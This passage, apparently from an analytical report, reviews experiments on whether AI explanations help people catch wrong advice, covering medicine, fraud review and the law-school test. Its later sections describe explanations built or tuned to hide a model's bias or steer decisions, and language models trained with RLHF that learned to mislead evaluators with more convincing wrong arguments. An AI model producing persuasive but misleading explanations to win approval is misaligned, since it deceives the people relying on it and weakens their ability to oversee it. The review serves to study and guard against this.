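People who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, both when the switch corrected a mistake and when it introduced one. The harmful switches were linked to greater trust in the AI's competence and to a feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can lead people to follow wrong advice through these two attitudes.

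The study randomised whether people saw explanations, but not whether they found the AI transparent. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105) and helpful ones (0.039), and with 200 people neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The study gives a reasonable account of how trust might lead people into mistakes, but it doesn't show that explanations made decisions worse.

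### Where explanations helped

The clearest success comes from a newer experiment with the law-school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct. One group saw only the answers. Others also saw the model's own explanations, expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, or the probability the model gave to each option.

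| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Corrected" means that the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and picked the right one, which is harder than just rejecting it. The model's explanations improved both rates by about 20 points or more, and only the students who saw them scored above the AI's 60%. Those students also gave the highest average trust ratings, so in this case a trust survey would have identified the best design.

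Each group had only 20 students, all with a background in science or technology. The paper also prints the same test statistic for the differences in accuracy and in correction, which suggests a copying error. Still, a 24-point gain in accuracy is much larger than anything Bansal and colleagues found on the same kind of question.

One possible reason is how the wrong explanations were produced. Bansal and colleagues wrote a logical supporting argument for each wrong option, matching the arguments for right ones in tone and length. If ChatGPT-5 was justifying its own wrong answers, its arguments may have contained visible flaws, like the contradictions that Kim and colleagues found. Nobody has tested this. If it is true, training a model to write smoother explanations could remove the clues that helped these students.

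The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel in a pattern. In a separate experiment with 100 students, adding written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing the answer alone. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, though the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant.

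Another 27 students solved such puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words are a poor fit for a spatial problem, but the model and the quality of the explanations also differed between the puzzles and the law-school questions.

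Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found much better teamwork between people and AI in a trivia tournament. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Someone who always knew which AI to pick would have been right 78% of the time.

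Explanations may have helped a little. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But every AI answer came with an explanation, so there was no comparison with unexplained answers. When a researcher watched recordings of the teams revising their answers, explanations seemed to guide only 4% of those decisions, while agreement between the two AI systems seemed to guide 55%.

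The players also judged explanations partly by the wrong features, tending to choose those that contained quotations or echoed the wording of the question. Coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right. Evidence from the question was the only feature that both attracted players and indicated a right answer.

Explanations also helped in the maze experiments described earlier, where a highlighted path reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the path made mistakes easy to see. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) in which explanations improved decisions.

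### What the meta-analyses pooled

The meta-analysis closest to this question, published by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues in 2022, combines the results of many experiments. Marusich and colleagues cite it as showing that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions beyond what the AI's predictions achieve alone. The meta-analysis predates most of the research on explanations written by language models.

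*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), one of the best-known recent meta-analyses, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. It compared people working with an AI to either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse. They tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. This is a reason to doubt that adding a person improves on a strong AI, but it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

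Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

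In this newer analysis, the gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). The comparison is between different experiments, which also varied in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so it does not prove that explanations work, although a supplier could easily quote it as proof. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

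The analysis also measures the gain relative to people working without AI, so the same pattern would appear if explanations only made people follow a good AI more often.

### How often explanations help, harm or do nothing

The experiments by Bansal, Kim, Marusich, Palod, Cohen and their colleagues covered nine tasks on which people's accuracy can be compared with and without explanations. Explanations clearly raised overall accuracy on one task, the newer law-school questions. Accuracy was also slightly higher with explanations on Kim and colleagues' factual questions and Palod and colleagues' science problems, but these gains were uncertain. Explanations made no reliable difference on the other six tasks.

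The results are worse in the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. Explanations made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, or appeared to, on five tasks and made them better at it on two. They made no reliable difference on the visual puzzles, and their effect on the science problems depended on the kind of explanation.

These counts can't give the odds for a new product, because researchers chose the tasks, often selected cases so that the AI would err more than usual, and mostly tested small groups. The counts do suggest that a buyer should expect little or no change in overall accuracy and check how users respond to wrong advice before assuming an explanation is harmless.

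How much that matters depends on how often the AI is wrong and what its mistakes cost. If explanations changed the insurer's acceptance rates as much as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and the system were right on 850 of 1,000 claims, handlers would reject correct advice about 94 fewer times and accept wrong advice about 7 more times. The explanations would be worth having unless accepting wrong advice cost more than about 14 times as much as rejecting correct advice. The explanations Marusich and colleagues tested increased reliance without improving accuracy. With explanations like those, the insurer would lose money if accepting wrong advice cost more than rejecting correct advice.

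## Results with doctors and other professionals

Most of the experiments described so far used members of the public, as did 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Professionals may be harder to mislead. A doctor might notice that a system's reasons make no medical sense, even if an online worker judging hotel reviews would miss a similar mistake.

### Heatmaps and a deliberately biased model

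In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

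Anyone who could read the heatmaps could see the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

| Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) | AI's prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
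|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, with an uncertainty range from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have undone more than half of the biased model's damage, or they may have added to it. This result is too uncertain to support the university's claim that clinicians can't catch bad advice even with an explanation. US regulators had asked for transparent models so that clinicians could review the reasoning, but the result is also too uncertain to justify relying on that review as a safeguard.

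The heatmaps did no visible harm. On the central estimates, the AI without heatmaps would improve diagnosis overall if biased predictions affected fewer than about 20% of cases. With heatmaps, that threshold would rise to about 33%.

Specialists reading scans also seem to gain little from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction, but that extra 0.8 points could easily be chance.

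### Pointing to the place on the X-ray

A 2024 experiment compared two kinds of AI explanation for chest X-rays. The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Some saw boxes around the important areas of the X-ray, while others saw a typical X-ray of the condition the AI suggested. The AI's advice was simulated, and it was right in six of the eight cases.

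| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians right when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians right when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right, but the small difference on wrong advice could be due to chance. With advice that is right 75% of the time, these rates give physicians an overall accuracy of about 70% with typical examples and 75% with boxes, which is no better than the AI alone.

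The biggest gain was on a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly when shown boxes and 46% when shown a typical example. A box can show a reader where to look for a fracture, which fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. But physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, so some may have checked it less.

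Radiologists drew the boxes by hand, and a real system may place them less accurately. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so the results can't show whether either kind is better than none.

### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, and a choice scored 1 if the experts considered it best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor. Clinicians averaged 0.357 alone and 0.356 with recommendations, although always choosing the recommended drug would have scored 0.667.

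Some recommendations came with the four parts of the patient's history that had influenced them most. Others came with prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Still others came with a placebo explanation, which was just a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes.

| Explanation | Score when the recommendation was right | Score when it was wrong |
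|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations with an explanation based on the patient's history led to significantly worse choices than no recommendation. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because wrong recommendations also lowered scores without it. The scores were 0.262 with the explanation and 0.298 without it, and their uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

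There are also reasons to doubt the data. The average clinician scored below what the experts called a fair choice. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning, a fifth of the sample, chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. The researchers recruited participants through social media and paid each a $20 gift card, so some may not have been trying. The study is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much psychiatrists would gain from such a system.

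### Explanations written by language models

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results for explanations. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

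Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The table shows how often they followed the AI, and the ranges reflect separate figures for sound and faulty explanations.

| Format | AI's accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
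| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five (first suggestion) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they didn't, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot the AI's mistakes. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) than when it was sound (91%), which is hard to explain if they were checking the steps.

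A simpler explanation is that asking GPT-4 to reason made its diagnoses more accurate, and radiologists followed more of the correct ones. The reasoning format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI was right. It had no significant effect when the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded many of the cases where help mattered most.

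The list of five did worst. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes doctors feel it covers every possibility. The AI made mistakes on different cases in each format, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, designers can't assume that showing alternatives will make professionals more critical, although arguments on both sides seemed to help the school-leavers in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

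Citations are another common way to support an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions before and after seeing its answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

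The doctors also recorded whether each citation supported CORA's answer.

| | Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | Doctor right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation judged supportive | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| No citation judged supportive | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors usually gave up their own correct answer. It was still reasonable for them to take the citations seriously, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation, compared with 66% of the others.

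The study doesn't show that the citations changed anyone's mind, because nobody saw CORA's answers without them. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may also have read its sources more generously. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

### Fraud analysts

The closest real match to the insurer's claims handlers comes from online shopping. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) had three professional fraud analysts review a large retailer's past transactions. The analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They first saw only the transaction data, then also a model's risk score, and then also explanations of the score.

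LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter are popular methods for estimating how much each feature contributed to a model's score. The researchers compared them with two sham explanations, one highlighting random features and the other highlighting irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp. Each row of the table covers 500 transactions.

| What the analysts saw | Possible revenue lost to wrong decisions | Seconds per transaction | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
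|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

None of the three explanation methods significantly improved analysts' decisions compared with the score alone, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per transaction. Analysts caught less fraud with every kind of explanation, but the differences were not statistically significant, and each group of 500 transactions contained only about 75 frauds.

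Analysts were most accurate when they used LIME, but they also lost the most revenue. Only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time while catching no fraud.

In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, the researchers had concluded that explanations improved accuracy. Half of the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, and the researchers ignored the value of each transaction and the different costs of the two kinds of mistake. A supplier could truthfully quote the earlier result to a buyer whose staff would gain nothing from the explanations.

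The later experiment also has a weakness, because the analysts saw the versions in sequence. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, so it may have slowed them partly because it was new. In interviews, they said they would rather have explanations that directed them to the relevant information and saved them time.

### Where expertise helped

Experience can protect people from wrong advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI.

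| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a test without incorrect suggestions would have shown almost no benefit from experience. The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so it can't show whether explanations would have changed the result.

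*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a more direct test by Xu and colleagues, who gave explanations written by language models to lay people and primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions. With these explanations, lay people deferred more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice.

The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also seem to have judged advice better than the lay people in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. The doctors switched to the right answer in 64% of cases where only CORA was right, and gave up their own right answer in 35% of cases where only they were right. The gap between those rates was 29 points, compared with about 8 points for the lay people who saw explanations. The tasks were very different, but it makes sense that people who know a subject are better able to decide when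 to change their minds.

Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its mistakes. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Half of the physicians were given error-free suggestions, while the others were given some with serious mistakes. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the mistakes were in three of the six cases, and that the average scores were 84.9% when all the suggestions were error-free and 73.3% when some were flawed. The difference comes from the mistakes, since both groups had ChatGPT, although the newsletter attributes it to using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

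### What professionals' ratings revealed

These studies mostly asked professionals how useful the advice was or how confident they felt, instead of giving them a trust questionnaire. Their answers poorly predicted which explanation worked best. Physicians were more accurate when the X-ray advice included boxes, but they did not reliably rate that advice as more useful. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study found all three formats about equally helpful, but those who saw the list of five followed at least twice as many wrong diagnoses.

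The fraud analysts said they were sure of their decisions more often with the three real explanation methods than with the score alone, by over 10 percentage points, but their decisions were no better. Their confidence fell back when the explanations were random or irrelevant, and they rated that information much lower, so they could evidently recognise a bad explanation.

As in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study, ratings of individual pieces of advice were more informative, at least when they came from specialists. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than incorrect advice on a scale from −4 to 4. For the other physicians, the difference was 0.39.

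### From vignettes to practice

Vignettes let researchers show many professionals the same mistake without endangering patients, but they leave out much of the job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on language models uses fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a consultation, the advice arrives while the doctor is still asking questions and forming ideas, so a bad suggestion could do more harm by stopping the doctor from asking the question that would expose it. But a doctor with a real patient can order another test and has more reason to be careful.

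Researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues gave ten correct suggestions, followed by 40 of which 12 were wrong. Professionals might be less watchful with a real system that made mistakes less often, so these experiments may underestimate the share of wrong advice they would accept in everyday use. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so it could not measure how often people accepted wrong advice.

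Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which doctors' notes were similar whether or not a chatbot had assisted with the consultation. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. It is some evidence against wholesale copying, but a few wrong suggestions could have influenced decisions without changing the general pattern of the notes.

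The fraud study comes closer to everyday work, since it used real transactions, the retailer's own risk model and all the analysts available for the job. But the analysts said the experiment lacked the continuing feedback they normally learn from. Such feedback might teach them to ignore a poor explanation or make better use of a good one.

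## What happens when explanations are selected or trained for approval

An error in the trust rating of a single explanation does limited harm, since the rating could as easily be too low as too high. The harm grows when a team compares many explanations and keeps the one with the highest rating, because that rating is likely to be too high. Such errors would cancel out across all the designs, but users see only the selected one.

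### Choosing the best-rated of 100 designs

Suppose the insurer has 100 explanation designs, each with a trust score T = D + S. D is how much the design helps claims handlers decide, and S is its persuasiveness, meaning everything else that raises the score, such as length or polish. D and S are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. D has a standard deviation of 1 and S has a standard deviation of 3, so T has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.16.

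The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the trust scores is 3.16, so the winning design scores about 2.51 × 3.16 = 7.9 on average. D accounts for one-tenth of the variance in trust scores and, because the distributions are normal, for one-tenth of a high score on average. The winner's D is therefore about 0.8, and persuasive pull makes up the other 7.1 points.

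That is a real gain, but a small one. A team that could choose by D directly would gain 2.5.

Suppose each unit of pull also lowers decision quality by 0.2 units, because it leads handlers to accept wrong advice. The winner's expected quality is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 7.1, or about −0.6, so the team would have done better, on average, by picking a design at random.

| Designs compared | Change in quality if pull is harmless | Change if each unit of pull costs 0.2 |
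|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 10 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 100 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| 10,000 | +1.2 | −1.0 |

If each unit of pull lowers quality by k, the expected quality of a design with trust score T is (1 − 9k)T/10. When k is above 1/9, or about 0.11, choosing by trust therefore lowers expected quality, and every extra design the team tries lowers it further. If D and S had equal spreads, selection would lower quality only when k exceeded 1.

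The spreads and penalties in the table are invented, so they can't be used to predict what would happen with a real product. They do show why comparing one pair of designs reveals little about the method. If pull is harmless, the more trusted of two designs is the better one about 60% of the time. If pull carries a penalty of 0.2, the figure is 43%. It would take tests of many pairs to distinguish either rate from a coin toss.

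### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted the ways in which a target can stop tracking its goal into four kinds. Each can occur with explanations.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing the errors that raised it | The most trusted of 100 designs owes nine-tenths of its score to persuasive pull |
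| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones | Clearer writing helps handlers at first, but a perfectly smooth paragraph has none of the contradictions that give wrong advice away |
| Causal | The measure and the goal rise together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal | Handlers who know the system well both trust it and decide well, so the team adds a reassuring badge, which raises trust but teaches nobody anything |
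| Adversarial | Someone with different aims learns what the measure is and works to it | A supplier knows that the insurer buys on trust ratings and tunes its explanations to win them |

These failures also need different remedies. A more precise questionnaire would remove some of the random error behind regressional failure, but the reassuring badge would inflate the ratings just as much. If a supplier is gaming the ratings, the insurer would do better to run its own test on cases the supplier hasn't seen.

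### When a few explanations are extremely persuasive

Extreme values are very rare on a normal curve, so selection can turn out differently if a few explanations are far more persuasive than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same equation as the insurer's model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an independent error. They find that the effect of stricter selection on the goal depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

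If the goal and the error both follow normal curves, the goal keeps rising. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential curve, which makes large errors more common, the goal rises and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, which makes large errors more common still, the goal rises at first but then falls back to the average of the unselected designs.

In the power-law case, an enormous score is almost certainly due to an enormous error. An error that large could raise the score of a useless design almost as easily as that of a useful one, so the score no longer shows how much the design helps.

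El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. Even if the measure's correlation with the goal is 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. In the insurer's model, the correlation between trust and real help is only 0.32.

In these examples the goal never falls below the average of the unselected designs, because the errors are independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the loss can be unlimited if the largest errors occur where the goal is worst. This could plausibly happen with explanations. Little real evidence supports wrong advice, but an explanation that invents evidence can include whatever would convince the reader. The most persuasive explanations may therefore be among the least helpful.

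They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimated how much its past recommendations would shape a user's tastes. The designers' measure had a 0.8 correlation with the true score. Of 100,000 versions of the system, the one that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The best true score available was 56,539.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal reaches that minimum faster when extreme errors are rarer, so a team can't judge the danger just from how common extreme scores are.

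They also conclude that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, selection still raises the goal even if the two are linked. But their proof assumes that the goal varies more than the error. The insurer's model doesn't meet that assumption, and when each unit of pull lowers quality by 0.2, quality falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

Neither paper measured real explanations. A seven-point questionnaire can't produce extreme scores, so the results for power laws probably matter less for the insurer's survey than for a language model trained against an automatic score with no upper limit.

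### Accurate summaries of a biased model

Some researchers have built misleading explanations to see how far they could shift people's trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the facts the students wanted.

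Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of three simplified sets of rules that served as explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
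| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's outputs on 97% to 99% of new cases, so an auditor who checked only that match would have passed them all. Such a close match is possible because other facts, such as a postcode, can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can even match a model perfectly while hiding which facts the model uses.

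The students responded sensibly, rejecting the model when race and gender appeared in the rules. Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The experiment measured willingness to deploy the model, so it doesn't show how judges would decide actual bail cases.

Letting people ask their own questions may help. Six other participants could explore different explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish that this works.

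### Reasons for almost any decision

A system that justifies one decision at a time has more freedom, because its reasons don't have to be consistent across cases. Zhou and Joachims (*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, 2023) simulated such a system using public records of people arrested in Florida. It justified each decision by naming a few facts about the person and stating that people who shared them were significantly more, or less, likely than average to reoffend. It never mentioned race, sex or age, and anyone could check its claims against the records.

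For 68% of the 1,235 people in the test, the system could find a valid justification for calling them high-risk and another for calling them low-risk. It could justify 88% of the decisions of a deliberately racist model, compared with 92% for a model that was always right and 83% for one that decided at random.

For the remaining 389 people, the system could justify only one of the two decisions, and that decision was right for 286 of them. Only these justifications carried any information about the decision, and a person reading one could not tell which group they were in.

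Comparing many cases exposes some of the contradictions. Zhou and Joachims measured how often people who fitted the same justification received the same decision. The figure was 67% for the risk scores the Florida courts used, 61% for the racist model and 66% for the perfect one. Simple justifications always have exceptions, so no obvious cut-off separates an honest system from a racist one.

A much clearer sign appeared when the researchers allowed race as a reason. The figure for the racist model rose from 62% to 92%, while the figures for the other three models hardly changed. An auditor could run this comparison with only the cases and the decisions, without the supplier's explanations.

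This was a simulation without participants, so it shows that checkable reasons are available for most decisions but not that people would accept them.

### Tuning explanations to a model of the user

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested what happens when software adjusts explanations to steer people toward a particular decision. They first recorded how 272 people responded to an AI's advice and explanations on four tasks, which were judging someone's income, predicting reoffending, and spotting biased or toxic text. They then trained a model on these records to predict whether a person would follow the advice, which it did correctly 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

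They then used the model to adjust the weights shown beside each feature or word, and tested the results on 1,189 new people. Some saw ordinary explanations from LIME or SHAP, the method TreeSHAP is based on. Others saw explanations tuned to make participants treat two groups differently, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. A third set saw explanations tuned towards the answer most likely to be right.

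Explanations tuned for bias made decisions significantly less fair by at least one measure on three of the four tasks, with weaker evidence on the fourth. Explanations tuned for accuracy made people significantly more accurate on every task except spotting toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

People who saw tuned explanations of either kind rated them about the same as other people rated the ordinary ones, with no significant differences in trust, usefulness, transparency or satisfaction. In the insurer's model, Li and Yin's explanations had similar T but very different effects on decisions, so a team choosing by ratings could easily have picked a harmful one.

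Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the manipulation. This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and the researchers compared participants' ratings without asking them to look for anything suspicious. Someone who saw two versions side by side might well notice a difference.

The tuned explanations, including those that improved decisions, did not faithfully report how the AI had reached its answer. Li and Yin produced them without access to the AI and required only that the weights add up in favour of its advice. The result is promising for training explanations on human decisions, but the same method served both purposes, and its effect depended on the target the researchers gave it.

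### Training language models for approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of convincing but wrong explanations, RLHF can favour such explanations.

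Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models that are now several generations old. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. People with relevant experience then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right and ten minutes to judge each program.

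The researchers trained the reading model once with a task-specific reward, based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a general reward, based on data from a public website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies. For programming, the reward came from an automatic stand-in for the simple tests people tend to run.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
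|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. If it had not changed at all, the figures in the table would mean that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. In the programming task, evaluators would have approved correct programs about as often as before. With the task-specific reward, they would have approved fewer correct answers. Their error rate with that reward was 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

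The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before training, the reading model often started an argument for one answer and ended it in favour of the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. This supports the suspicion from the law-school experiments that smoother explanations can remove the clues that help people catch mistakes.

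However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious flaws in the training. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all, so it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

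Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall.

They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't test the results on people. The programming task had a milder version of the same issue, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators don't have time to read everything, but didn't mention this choice in their paper.

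The finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, but the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It is better evidence of what happens when nobody in the training process can check the answer. The insurer could accidentally recreate that situation by asking staff to rate explanations without showing them the claim files.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were right. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

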